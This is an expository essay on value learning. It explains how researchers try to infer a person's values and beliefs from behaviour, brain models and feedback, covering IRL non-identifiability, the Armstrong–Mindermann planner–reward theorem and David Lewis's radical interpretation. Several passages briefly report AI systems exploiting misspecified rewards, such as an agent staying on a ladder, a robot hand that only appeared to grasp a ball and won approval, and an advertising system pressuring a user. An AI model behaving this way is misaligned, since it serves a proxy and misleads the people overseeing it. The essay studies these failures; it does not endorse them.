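# Extracting human values from a model of a person: conflicting judgements, internal world-models and the search for beliefs

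## What it means to read values out of a model of a person

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that tries to build AI systems that learn what people value and act on it. Most methods infer what a person wants from the choices they observe the person making. A smaller group of researchers want to start from a model of how the person thinks. They would look in that model for the person's picture of the world and for the person's likes and dislikes about the things in that picture, then assemble the person's values from these.

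Suppose Nora likes dancing, likes the taste of sugar and wants to stay healthy. Her liking for dancing belongs to a plan for the evening that includes a hall, a band, some friends and a last bus. Her liking for sugar belongs to a sensation that lasts a few seconds and involves almost nothing else. Her wish to stay healthy belongs to a picture of her whole life, which spans decades but has little detail. On an ordinary Friday, these values conflict. Dancing until two makes the evening better but is bad for her weak ankle, and the doughnuts at the interval taste good but are slightly bad for her long-term health. If a friend asks her which value matters most, her answer may well depend on which picture she has in mind at that moment.

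Psychologists would not find this very strange. According to a presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science, people are often bad at recognising their own goals, and those goals often contradict each other. The columnist, for example, would rather write than scroll through bad news, but scrolls anyway.

### The person, her picture of the world, and a model of her

Nora's internal world-model is the simplified picture she uses to predict, imagine and plan. Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, compares such a picture to an *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob Johann von Uexküll's term for the world as an animal models it. *The AI is the model* (Steiner, 2019) describes a tick's umwelt as consisting largely of things to climb on and of mammals, which the tick recognises by a smell and a body temperature. Nora's is much richer, with doughnuts and last buses in it, but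 it is still selective and probably leaves out insulin receptors.

A belief is something in this picture that Nora takes to be true, for instance that the hall closes at two. A desire is a state of things in the picture that she is inclined to bring about. A judgement is her evaluation of something in the picture as better or worse. It need not lead to action. She can think the old band is better than the new one without doing anything about it. "Value" is the least precise of these words. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* says that the field has no agreed precise definition and instead uses "stuff people care about". The researchers who want to start from a person's thinking see values as mostly a large collection of judgements, many of which conflict.

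A human model is a model, in a researcher's theory or in an AI, of how Nora or people in general think and act. It is easy to confuse with Nora's own world-model, which is in her head and describes the world, and both are easy to confuse with Nora herself, a physical person with a brain. A good human model of Nora has to include a copy of her world-model.

The difference matters because mistakes in the two models need different corrections. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. This mistake is in the smoker's world-model. If an AI watched the smoker and concluded that they don't care about health, that mistake would be in the AI's human model. Telling the smoker how smoking damages the lungs would correct the smoker's mistake but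 not the AI's.

An AI also has a world-model of its own. A model's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world, and Steiner calls the world-model with which an AI predicts best its "native ontology". He argues that when he wants to go to the gym, "gym" and "go" are parts of his own inner world, so his desire is not for a state in the AI's native ontology, which may contain no gyms. In Steiner's phrase, "abstraction is contagious", so a designer cannot just add one special object, a human with desires, to an AI's physics. The AI also needs the human's concept of a gym.

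One reader doubted this in the discussion under another of Steiner's 2019 posts, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*. The reader asked why there would be a problem if an AI understood the level below human concepts and found a good way to express human values at that level. Steiner replied that "healthy" and an organ-by-organ description of a working body pick out much the same outcomes with today's technology, but different ones with better technology. Someone who wants to be healthy might then be content to become a cyborg, while someone who wants that particular arrangement of organs would refuse. The reader also pointed out that human brains differ in how they encode things, yet travellers still learn what foreigners value. Steiner replied that travellers do this by learning the foreigners' concepts, usually in conversation, whereas many value-learning schemes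 give the AI only a snippet of behaviour. The exchange leaves open how far an AI's ontology will differ from a human one, which will depend on the AI.

In *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner argues that no single level of description holds a person's true wants, so a model of Nora can't simply copy her values from her. He compares people to a thermostat with one sensor, one set point and one switch for the furnace. An observer can treat it as wanting the house at the set point. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about them, and it now behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs warm. The observer can keep correcting the description until it covers every case, but by then it describes voltages and no longer mentions wanting. Similarly, in the environment of his ancestors Steiner would act like someone who wants fresh fruit, but with Doritos on the shelf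 he acts like someone who wants things that taste good. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher whose work is central to this subject, agrees. His *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) argues that attributing preferences to someone is an interpretation people choose for a purpose, and that it feels like a plain fact because people all make it in much the same way.

A commenter on the thermostat post objected that people, unlike thermostats, can look inward and report what they want, so a good model of a person's desires must also model their introspection. Steiner mostly accepted this, but added that introspection is much better at producing talk than a ranking of states of the universe. If he and Armstrong are right, nobody can check an extracted set of values against an original stored in the brain, so a researcher has to say beforehand what would count as getting them right.

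### Why a designer would want values in this form

The standard formal representation of a person's values is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better. Economists can build one from choices alone, using which of any two options the person prefers, or whether they are indifferent, without knowing why. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, considers the omission of these reasons the main defect of the utility function as an account of human value, worse than the well-known inconsistency of people's choices.

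One of Sotala's examples comes from a task for small children. A child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the treats on the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. A function fitted to their choices would record a preference for fewer treats. In a legal example, American landowners owned the air above their land to an indefinite height until aeroplanes arrived. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it took little from landowners that they cared about and opened up air travel. Nobody could reach that conclusion from a record showing only that people prefer ownership to extend upwards without limit, because it would leave out their reasons.

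De Font-Reaulx makes the same complaint more exact. People care about many outcomes toward which they have never had occasion to show an attitude. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, and no one has ever seen him run from one. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem, and he proposes to solve it by deriving some values from others, by way of the person's beliefs. In his formula the value of an outcome *o* is

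V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the person finds good or bad in *o* itself, and each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes, by the person's own lights, to some further outcome *xᵢ*. To compute it, take the expected value with respect to *xᵢ* if *o* happens and subtract the expected value if *o* does not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nora values the taste of a weekly doughnut at 2, a healthy old age at 100 and an unhealthy one at 0. She thinks her chance of a healthy old age is 80 per cent without the habit and 77 per cent with it. The impact is 77 − 80 = −3, so the habit's total value is 2 − 3 = −1. If she believed that doughnuts were harmless, the total would be +2, even though her tastes were the same. An AI that had her values and beliefs separately could make a fair guess at her attitude to a new sweetener before she had heard of it, while one that had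 only the final figure would have to start again.

But the formula assumes that Nora weighs the taste of sugar and a healthy old age on a single scale, and whether she has such a scale is part of what a researcher is trying to find out. In de Font-Reaulx's most persuasive cases, scorpions and unprecedented catastrophes, nearly all of a person's basic values support the same judgement. Dancing on a weak ankle is a harder case because those values may conflict.

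Some methods don't model the person's thinking at all. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents each value as a function that scores how well things in a given domain align with it, and a person's value system as a combination of these functions according to how important each value is to that person. The paper grants that people may not reason this way and hypothesises that the model can still represent the outcomes of their deliberation precisely enough. That may be true for a fixed domain, but it would be harder to sustain in cases like the aeroplane, where the judgement depends on the person's reasons.

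### How the idea developed

The reference entry *Value learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued against training an AI simply to maximise a reward, since the reward can differ from what people value, and proposed an agent that considers all possible utility functions. *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019) describes the ambitious form of the project as learning or writing down all of human values and later giving them to an AI to maximise.

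Kaj Sotala complained in 2016 that nobody had satisfactorily defined what a value learner should learn. His own definition borrows from reinforcement learning, in which *reward* is what an agent receives now and *value* is the reward it can expect from a state onwards. He proposed that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain stores at least part of their value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. For example, Nora associates "dance hall" with a pleasant feeling and "diabetes" with an unpleasant one. A value learner would map what she finds rewarding, then her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes.

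Sotala supported the link between feeling and value with studies of behaviour. Rats that normally dislike intense salt begin to want it when they lack salt, even before they have tasted it in that state, so their evaluation of salt changes with the body's needs, as a value function should. But wanting and liking can occur separately, and Sotala chose to build on liking because of an intuition that he says needs further investigation. He scored his framework against eight criteria, including psychological realism, testability, and room for inner conflict and for changing values. It did well on changing values, but it was still too vague to make new predictions and did not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, such as a smoker who wants to want to stop but keeps smoking.

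Armstrong's 2019 research agenda set out a complete procedure for extracting a person's values. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he divided it into two steps. The first identifies the person's internal models, which yield small pieces of preference, and the second combines those pieces into one overall preference. He described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He thought only the underdefinition was really hard to deal with, because people have no preferences at all about situations they have never considered. The procedure was meant to produce a utility function. Armstrong said he had no special admiration for utility functions, but he wanted a result that would not later drift in a direction nobody controlled.

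Steiner's posts of the same year examined the ability that Armstrong's procedure relies on most. To extract Nora's judgements along with the picture in which she makes them, an AI must already see her roughly as other people do. Steiner called this ability an artificial intentional stance, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He liked Armstrong's outline better than most, but thought too many of its parts were designed by hand. He wrote that an engineer learns how steel, concrete and water behave before drawing a dam, and that value-learning researchers did not yet have comparable knowledge of their own materials.

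### The steps, and what success would be at each

Taken together, these proposals give a task with six steps.

1. Choose the evidence. Behaviour alone cannot settle what Nora prefers, so the researcher adds other material, such as her words or recordings from her brain, and at least one normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a preference that no observation of behaviour can supply. The step succeeds if evidence and assumptions together leave one reading of Nora, or several whose differences would not matter to her.

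2. Find the beliefs, concepts and desires. A researcher can look for them by fitting a decision procedure to the brain, or by interpreting Nora as people interpret one another. In a successful result, something in the human model plays the part of her belief that sugar is bad for her. Changing it changes the model's predictions as a change of mind would change Nora, and it describes her in terms close to her own.

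3. Check what those internal states refer to. This is symbol grounding. A state that stands for "sugar" should vary with actual sugar, including in cases that the researcher did not use to find it.

4. Collect the judgements, each with its strength and with the mental picture it belongs to. The danger is that a question creates the opinion it was meant to find. The researcher has succeeded if Nora held the judgement already, or would have formed it without steering.

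5. Combine them. A good combination tells an AI what to do about Friday night without simply deleting the judgements that are awkward to fit. It also takes account of Nora's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish that she cared less about doughnuts.

6. Apply the result to situations outside Nora's picture of the world. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong compares this to physics, where "energy" before relativity and "energy" after it are different concepts with a clear continuity. An AI does this well if it carries a judgement over where the concept survives and notices where it does not.

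Researchers disagree about what the final product should be. One could in principle extract Armstrong's utility function and give it to another machine. Steiner doubts that anyone could build such a function, because people care about duration and change. It would have to rank whole histories of the world, which would make it too large to write down or use. His minimum requirement is an AI that predicts which actions would satisfy human values well, even if no separable part of it contains "the values". The six steps would still have to happen, but some might happen inside one large trained system, where they would be harder to inspect.

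Nobody has completed the six steps, for one person or for people in general. So far there are arguments, some formal results and experiments that bear on single steps. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews the wider literature and sorts it into six themes, which it describes as core open challenges. They include how people express priorities and how values change and combine. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that people have their strongest opinions about how to combine values, because they can see how the building blocks might fit together, but he thought finding the building blocks mattered more.

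## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

The most obvious way to learn what Nora values is to watch what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a formal version of this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can over time, using a reward function that gives a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.

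The method can work well. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what they believe is the method's largest published application. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function captured how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

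To work backwards like this, a researcher has to assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best action, or that they choose better actions more often and make random mistakes. This is probably close enough for a driver choosing between two roads home. But Nora makes her mistake with the doughnuts every Friday at the interval, so it isn't random, and a program that assumes mistakes are random will treat it as a preference.

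### What stays open even if she is rational

Suppose Nora makes no mistakes. Her behaviour then depends on her rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and her discount factor, which is how much less she cares about later rewards than about immediate ones. An observer sees only how often she takes each action in each situation. With ten situations and three actions, these frequencies give 20 independent numbers, but the rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 321 unknowns by Rawat and Rust's formula.

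Even an observer who knew her beliefs and her discount factor β could not pin down the reward. Let *h* be any function that gives a number to each situation. Then the reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation s′. Each step adds the discounted *h* of the place where Nora arrives and subtracts the *h* of the place she leaves, so over a whole evening the additions cancel, except for a constant that depends only on where she started. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from small tables of situations and actions to much more general spaces.

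These rival reward functions agree only in the environment where the observer watched her. If the last bus starts running an hour later, they may make different predictions about her evening. This makes her behaviour harder to predict, but observing her in both environments could help identify her reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a rational agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its reward up to a constant.

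In practice, observers also mistake means for ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment in which people compared short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. They presumably preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key. The system trained on their choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because it had learned a reward for being on the way to the key.

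Van Roy also gives a small formal example in which such a mistake has the worst possible result. An agent can reach a goal with a large reward *M* only through a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1 per visit. After reaching the goal, it must wait a long time for another chance. If a learned reward function credits the stepping stone with just *M*/20, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, for a true reward of −1 per step. An AI that gave queueing for the dance hall a twentieth of the credit for dancing might likewise keep Nora in the queue.

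### One policy, many planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how rational the person is. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy π lists what she does in every situation.
- The reward R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1.
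- The planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains all her skill, habits and biases.

A planner p and a reward R fit the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows all of π, including what Nora would do in situations that never arise. Watching her more therefore cannot help, even in a second environment.

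Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Nora's behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Several pairs of planner and reward fit Nora's behaviour. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits too. Let p_π be the planner that ignores the reward and returns π. Let p_g be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and let R_π be the reward that gives 1 to whatever Nora does and 0 to everything else.

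| Pair | Nora on this account | What an AI would do if it maximised this reward for her |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | She likes sugar, wants to be healthy, and gives in too easily at the interval | Help her enjoy herself and stay healthy |
| (−p, −R) | She dislikes sugar and wants to be ill, and systematically fails at both | Make her ill |
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing and acts by reflex | Nothing in particular |
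| (p_g, R_π) | She wants, at each moment, exactly what she does | Have her do what she does already |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She wants, at each moment, anything except what she does | Have her do anything else |

All five accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so their differences appear only when an AI acts on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by regret, the difference in value between what the AI does and the best it could have done. Applying an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

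The choice of pair also determines whether an AI has served someone or manipulated her. Suppose an advertising system gets Nora to buy a juicer. She may be rational and now want a juicer, or her wants may be unchanged and the system may have pressured her into acting against them. Both accounts fit her policy, since it already includes what she does under pressure.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

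When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that this preference does not rule out the Nora who wants to be ill. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. Any pair that fits contains everything needed to compute π, because one only has to apply p to R. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
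2. Anyone who has π can write down the strange pairs with a few more lines of code. "Return this policy whatever the reward" is very short. The pairs (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π) are therefore all close to the minimum.
3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs. The sensible pair and its exact opposite therefore have nearly the same complexity.
4. The sensible pair is probably well above the minimum.

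The second and third steps have been proved for programming languages in which operations such as negation are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, and human biases are irregular. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and people, and even within one person when the order of questions changes. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is doing the judging, which π does not contain.

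The conjecture may well be true, but the argument depends little on it. If it were false, the sensible pair would be about as simple as the strange ones, so a preference for simplicity would still give no reason to choose it, and the problem of the minus signs would remain.

Changing the measure of complexity does not seem to help either. A programming language could give the sensible pair a one-character name, but its designer would already have to know which pair is sensible. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each of the strange pairs has one trivial half. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two halves should be comparably complex. That requirement excludes the three strange pairs, but it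 does not exclude a pair that combines (p_π, 0) in some situations with (p_g, R_π) in the rest.

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Nobody who saw Nora wince at her ankle would think she had come to the hall to injure it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want, which a program could include through a scoring rule that favours competent planners. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They hope that a few normative assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what a person values.

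### Two cupboards

The planner in this formalism contains everything between reward and action, including false beliefs. Treating beliefs separately is useful because they make values hard to infer from behaviour even when the person is competent.

Nora is staying with a friend and opens the left of two kitchen cupboards. One cupboard holds coffee and the other holds tea. She may want coffee and think it is on the left, or want tea and think that the tea is on the left. Let *b* be the probability, before she moves, that she believes the coffee is on the left, and suppose that she is equally likely to want either drink, whatever she believes. Then

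P(wants coffee | opens left) = ½b / (½b + ½(1 − b)) = b.

If b is 0.5, the probability that she wants coffee is also 0.5, and the observer has learned nothing about what she wants. But if the friend told her where things were and she was 90 per cent likely to believe the coffee was on the left, that probability rises to 0.9.

The calculation so far assumes that she opens the cupboard she thinks holds what she wants. Let *e* be the probability that she opens the other one by mistake. The probability that she wanted coffee is then b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e. With b at 0.9 and e at 0.1, that is 0.82. If she always opened the wrong cupboard, it would be 0.1, and the same movement would be good evidence that she wanted tea. An observer therefore needs a probability for her belief and an assumption about her competence, neither of which the movement provides. A further observation can help the observer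 judge what she believed. If she finds tea, shuts the door and tries the right-hand cupboard, she probably wanted coffee, provided that she isn't just bad at looking for things.

Researchers had built programs for this kind of inference before Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two doughnut stores, and wrote a program that inferred a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from the paths they took. It allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which nearby rewards tempt people to abandon their plans. In one case, the noodle shop was closed and the person took a roundabout route to the cafe. The program kept several explanations open, including that the person was avoiding the doughnuts and that they wanted noodles but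 didn't know the shop was closed. The walk was evidence that the person liked noodles if they believed the shop was open, but it wasn't evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. When judges wrote their own explanations of a path, the three most common kinds were the ones the program scored highest. Another test described a person who went to a doughnut store twice and to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, because both doughnut trips could have been due to temptation. Barely a majority of the judges agreed (54 per cent, give or take 7 points). A program without a model of temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

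The program avoided the interpretation that Nora wants to be ill because it could not represent someone who reliably picks the worst option. Its noise setting ranged only from random choice to perfect choice. Excluding such a person is a reasonable normative assumption. Checking the results against human judges also introduces the judges' own normative assumptions, and Evans and colleagues named finding another standard as a priority for later work.

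*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to language models playing multi-round games. It jointly estimates a model's preferences and the flaws in its planning, so uncertainty about the planning carries over into the estimate of the preferences. It too assumes that the planner belongs to a chosen family.

### Learning from someone who is mistaken about what she saw

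False beliefs matter a great deal when people train AI systems by rating their behaviour. In a well-known simulation, people watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and people approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval as a response to what the person believed she saw. If the researcher knows she thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval is good evidence that she wants the ball held.

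In their formal set-up, a person evaluates behaviour by its features, such as whether a story is scary. Each complete course of behaviour ξ has true feature strengths λ(ξ), and the person attaches a weight R(ω) to each feature ω. The value of ξ to her is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω).

She does not rate ξ itself. She rates an observation *o*, such as a video, in which she believes the features to have strengths ε(o). Her feedback is therefore

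G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω).

The researcher knows the features, λ, ε and the feedback, and wants to find G.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns stories for a child. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, in that order, and the child hears four stories:

| Story | Features as the child sees them | Child's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −3 |
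| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 4 |

Let *n* be the weight of non-linear storytelling and *m* the weight of moral lessons. Story 2 gives n + m = 1 and story 4 gives 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict what the child will think of any new story, if these are the features that matter to her.

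Some feedback fits more than one set of values. This happens when the weights could change in a way that alters the values but leaves all the feedback the same and is consistent with the researcher's prior knowledge. Lang and Forré show that the remaining ambiguity consists exactly of the differences that changes consistent with the feedback and prior knowledge make to G. In symbols it is Λ(ker E ∩ V), where Λ turns weights into values, E turns weights into feedback, ker E contains the changes that don't affect the feedback, and V contains the weights that prior knowledge allows. The ambiguity vanishes when every change that doesn't affect the feedback also doesn't affect the true values. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible course of behaviour are a weighted sum of features that the person believed she saw.

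A reviewer's ratings of computer code can leave her values ambiguous. Suppose she rates four samples and overlooks a security hole in one of them. The other three have no holes, so she believes she has never rated code with one. Her scores are compatible with any weight on security holes, including a large positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to write insecure code. If the researcher adds a fifth sample with a hole that the reviewer notices, her score for it removes the ambiguity, even though she still misjudges the earlier sample. The researcher can correct for that mistake because the model of the reviewer's beliefs includes it.

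This improves on methods that treat every rating as a rating of what happened. But the researcher has to know what the reviewer believed about each sample, and can't learn that from the scores. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits, but that nobody could write it down without already knowing the person's values. They also prove that an imperfect belief model is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, though this is still a proposal in a theoretical paper.

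Lang and Forré also assume that the reviewer adds up her weights correctly and with the right sign when she gives a score. If she scored everything backwards, the method would return every weight with its sign reversed. A good model of her beliefs does not rule out the pair (−p, −R).

### What an observer can recover with more assumptions

Other recent results specify when choices do separate wants from beliefs. The method in *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) starts with options whose outcomes do not depend on anything the person is unsure of. In the kitchen, the observer holds out a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. If Nora takes the coffee, she wants coffee, wherever she thinks the jars are. The observer can then offer her a choice between getting a coffee only if the coffee jar is on the left and getting a coffee with a fixed probability *t*. The value of *t* at which she switches shows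 how confident she is that the jar is on the left. If her confidence varies from day to day, her choices over many days show how it is distributed.

Sometimes a researcher can assume what a person wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer what players believe about their chances from the directions in which they serve. Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming that people's expectations match the real probabilities, which would be a bad assumption about a visitor in an unfamiliar kitchen.

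*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who don't pay full attention to their options. In its simplest case, an analyst can in principle recover a person's beliefs, even false ones, from their decisions, but only after identifying all the person's utilities. Some of those utilities are hard to identify if the analyst doesn't already know the beliefs.

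These methods all assume that Nora takes what she thinks is best, apart from some structured noise or inattention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) relaxes that and gets a negative result. In its model, the log-odds that someone picks option *i* over option *j* are

ℓ = η + β(vᵢ − vⱼ),

where v is how much the person values each option, β (no longer a discount factor) is how much attention they give to the difference, and η is a default, a pull towards one option whatever its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nora picks the doughnut over an apple 73 per cent of the time, so that ℓ is about 1. She may value the doughnut by 1 more than the apple, with full attention and no default. But she may also value the apple by 2 more and have a habit of strength 3 that pulls her towards the doughnut. Any values at all will fit if the defaults are free. If the researcher sets the defaults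 to zero, her choices show which option she values more but not by how much, since a strong preference with little attention looks like a weak one with a lot.

The paper concludes that a Bayesian prior, a larger model or more data of the same kind cannot by themselves solve this. In the cupboard problem, the prior's figure of 0.9 came from outside, from what the friend had told Nora, and the observer's answer was only as good as that figure.

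### What looking inside could add

A commenter called Veedrac objected to the argument from minus signs. Even if simplicity cannot separate two formal pairs that differ only in sign, people are physical systems. Someone who competently pursues good outcomes would differ physically from someone "optimizing nega-competently for a bad outcome", and one of these might well be the simpler explanation of the person we observe.

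Armstrong replied that a preference is an interpretation, not a physical fact about either person. People find the good-seeking account simpler because they already have the mental machinery to see each other that way. An AI without that machinery would have to include it in the explanation, which would make the explanation long. Armstrong compared this to "Thor is angry", which people find easier to grasp than electromagnetism even though it is far more complicated.

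This answers the point about simplicity well, but the objection still has some force. Two people can behave identically but think differently, and the difference might be relevant to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example themselves. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. His cards are probably worse than hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and expects to win because of the cards, or she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects him to win because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls in both cases.

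If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would show whether she values money or love, which this single action does not. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. One could also watch the human Alice play other hands, for example when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that drawing conclusions from that already requires many normative assumptions.

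Reading the code shows what Alice values only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and nothing in a human brain is labelled. For example, if the quantity called "chance of winning" in the second program were actually Alice's chance of losing, the program would describe someone who wants money and trusts her reading of Bob.

Suppose a researcher found one state in Nora's brain that tracks how much sugar is on offer and moves her hand towards it, and another that tracks her long-term health and holds her hand back. This would make it much less plausible that she acts by pure reflex, or that she wants whatever she happens to do. But the researcher would still have to assume that a state that moves her towards something is a desire for it, rather than a dread of it that always misfires. The researcher would also have to decide whether the state that moves her hand towards the doughnut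 is one of her values or a fault in how she pursues them. Recording both states could show how strong each one is, but that wouldn't settle the question, because she may have a strong urge that she would rather not have.

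## Finding beliefs by fitting a decision procedure to the brain

No part of Nora's brain is labelled "wants sugar", so anyone looking for her beliefs and desires there needs a rule for identifying them. Several researchers have proposed similar rules. They treat the brain as a physical system, search for the formal account of it as a decision-maker that fits best overall, and call a brain state a belief or a desire if it has that role in the account. On this view, a state is Nora's belief that the hall closes at two because reading the poster caused it and because it makes her leave in time for the bus.

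### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. The facts include the mass and charge of his particles, his whole history and how he would move in other circumstances, all stated without reference to belief or desire. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis used this thought experiment to ask how far the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to propose a procedure for psychologists.

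His answer relies on the common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, words, perceptions and actions normally go together. A set of beliefs and desires can count as Karl's if it more or less conforms to that theory. Lewis drew six principles from it, and his preferred method starts with two of them:

- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, of all the things his body could do at a given moment, the one it does should have the highest expected utility by his own beliefs and desires.
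- **Charity.** Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, with allowance for the evidence and training he has had.

The other four principles concern language. For example, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter first treats speech as one more kind of behaviour, settles what Karl believes and wants, and then works out what his words mean.

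When Nora opens the left-hand cupboard in her friend's kitchen, Rationalization alone doesn't determine whether she wants coffee or tea. But if her friend told her that the coffee was on the left, Charity requires her beliefs to follow that evidence, which implies that she wants coffee. Charity also rules out the interpretation that Nora wants to be ill and thinks dancing will make her ill. Both principles are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann proved necessary.

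Charity also brings the interpreter's own values into the result. Lewis recognized this and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His more careful version of the principle says that some common set of basic values should lead approximately from the interpreter's beliefs to the interpreter's desires, and from Karl's beliefs to Karl's desires. He stressed "approximately" because Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel. Even so, if Nora had very unusual basic values, an interpreter would attribute ordinary ones to her wherever the other principles allowed it.

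Lewis later decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he described a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. Lewis held that even in a defective calculator, where this state lacks its usual causes and effects, it still stores that number, because it does so in calculators of that model generally. Likewise, the right interpretation of Karl is the one given by the scheme that works best for his whole kind.

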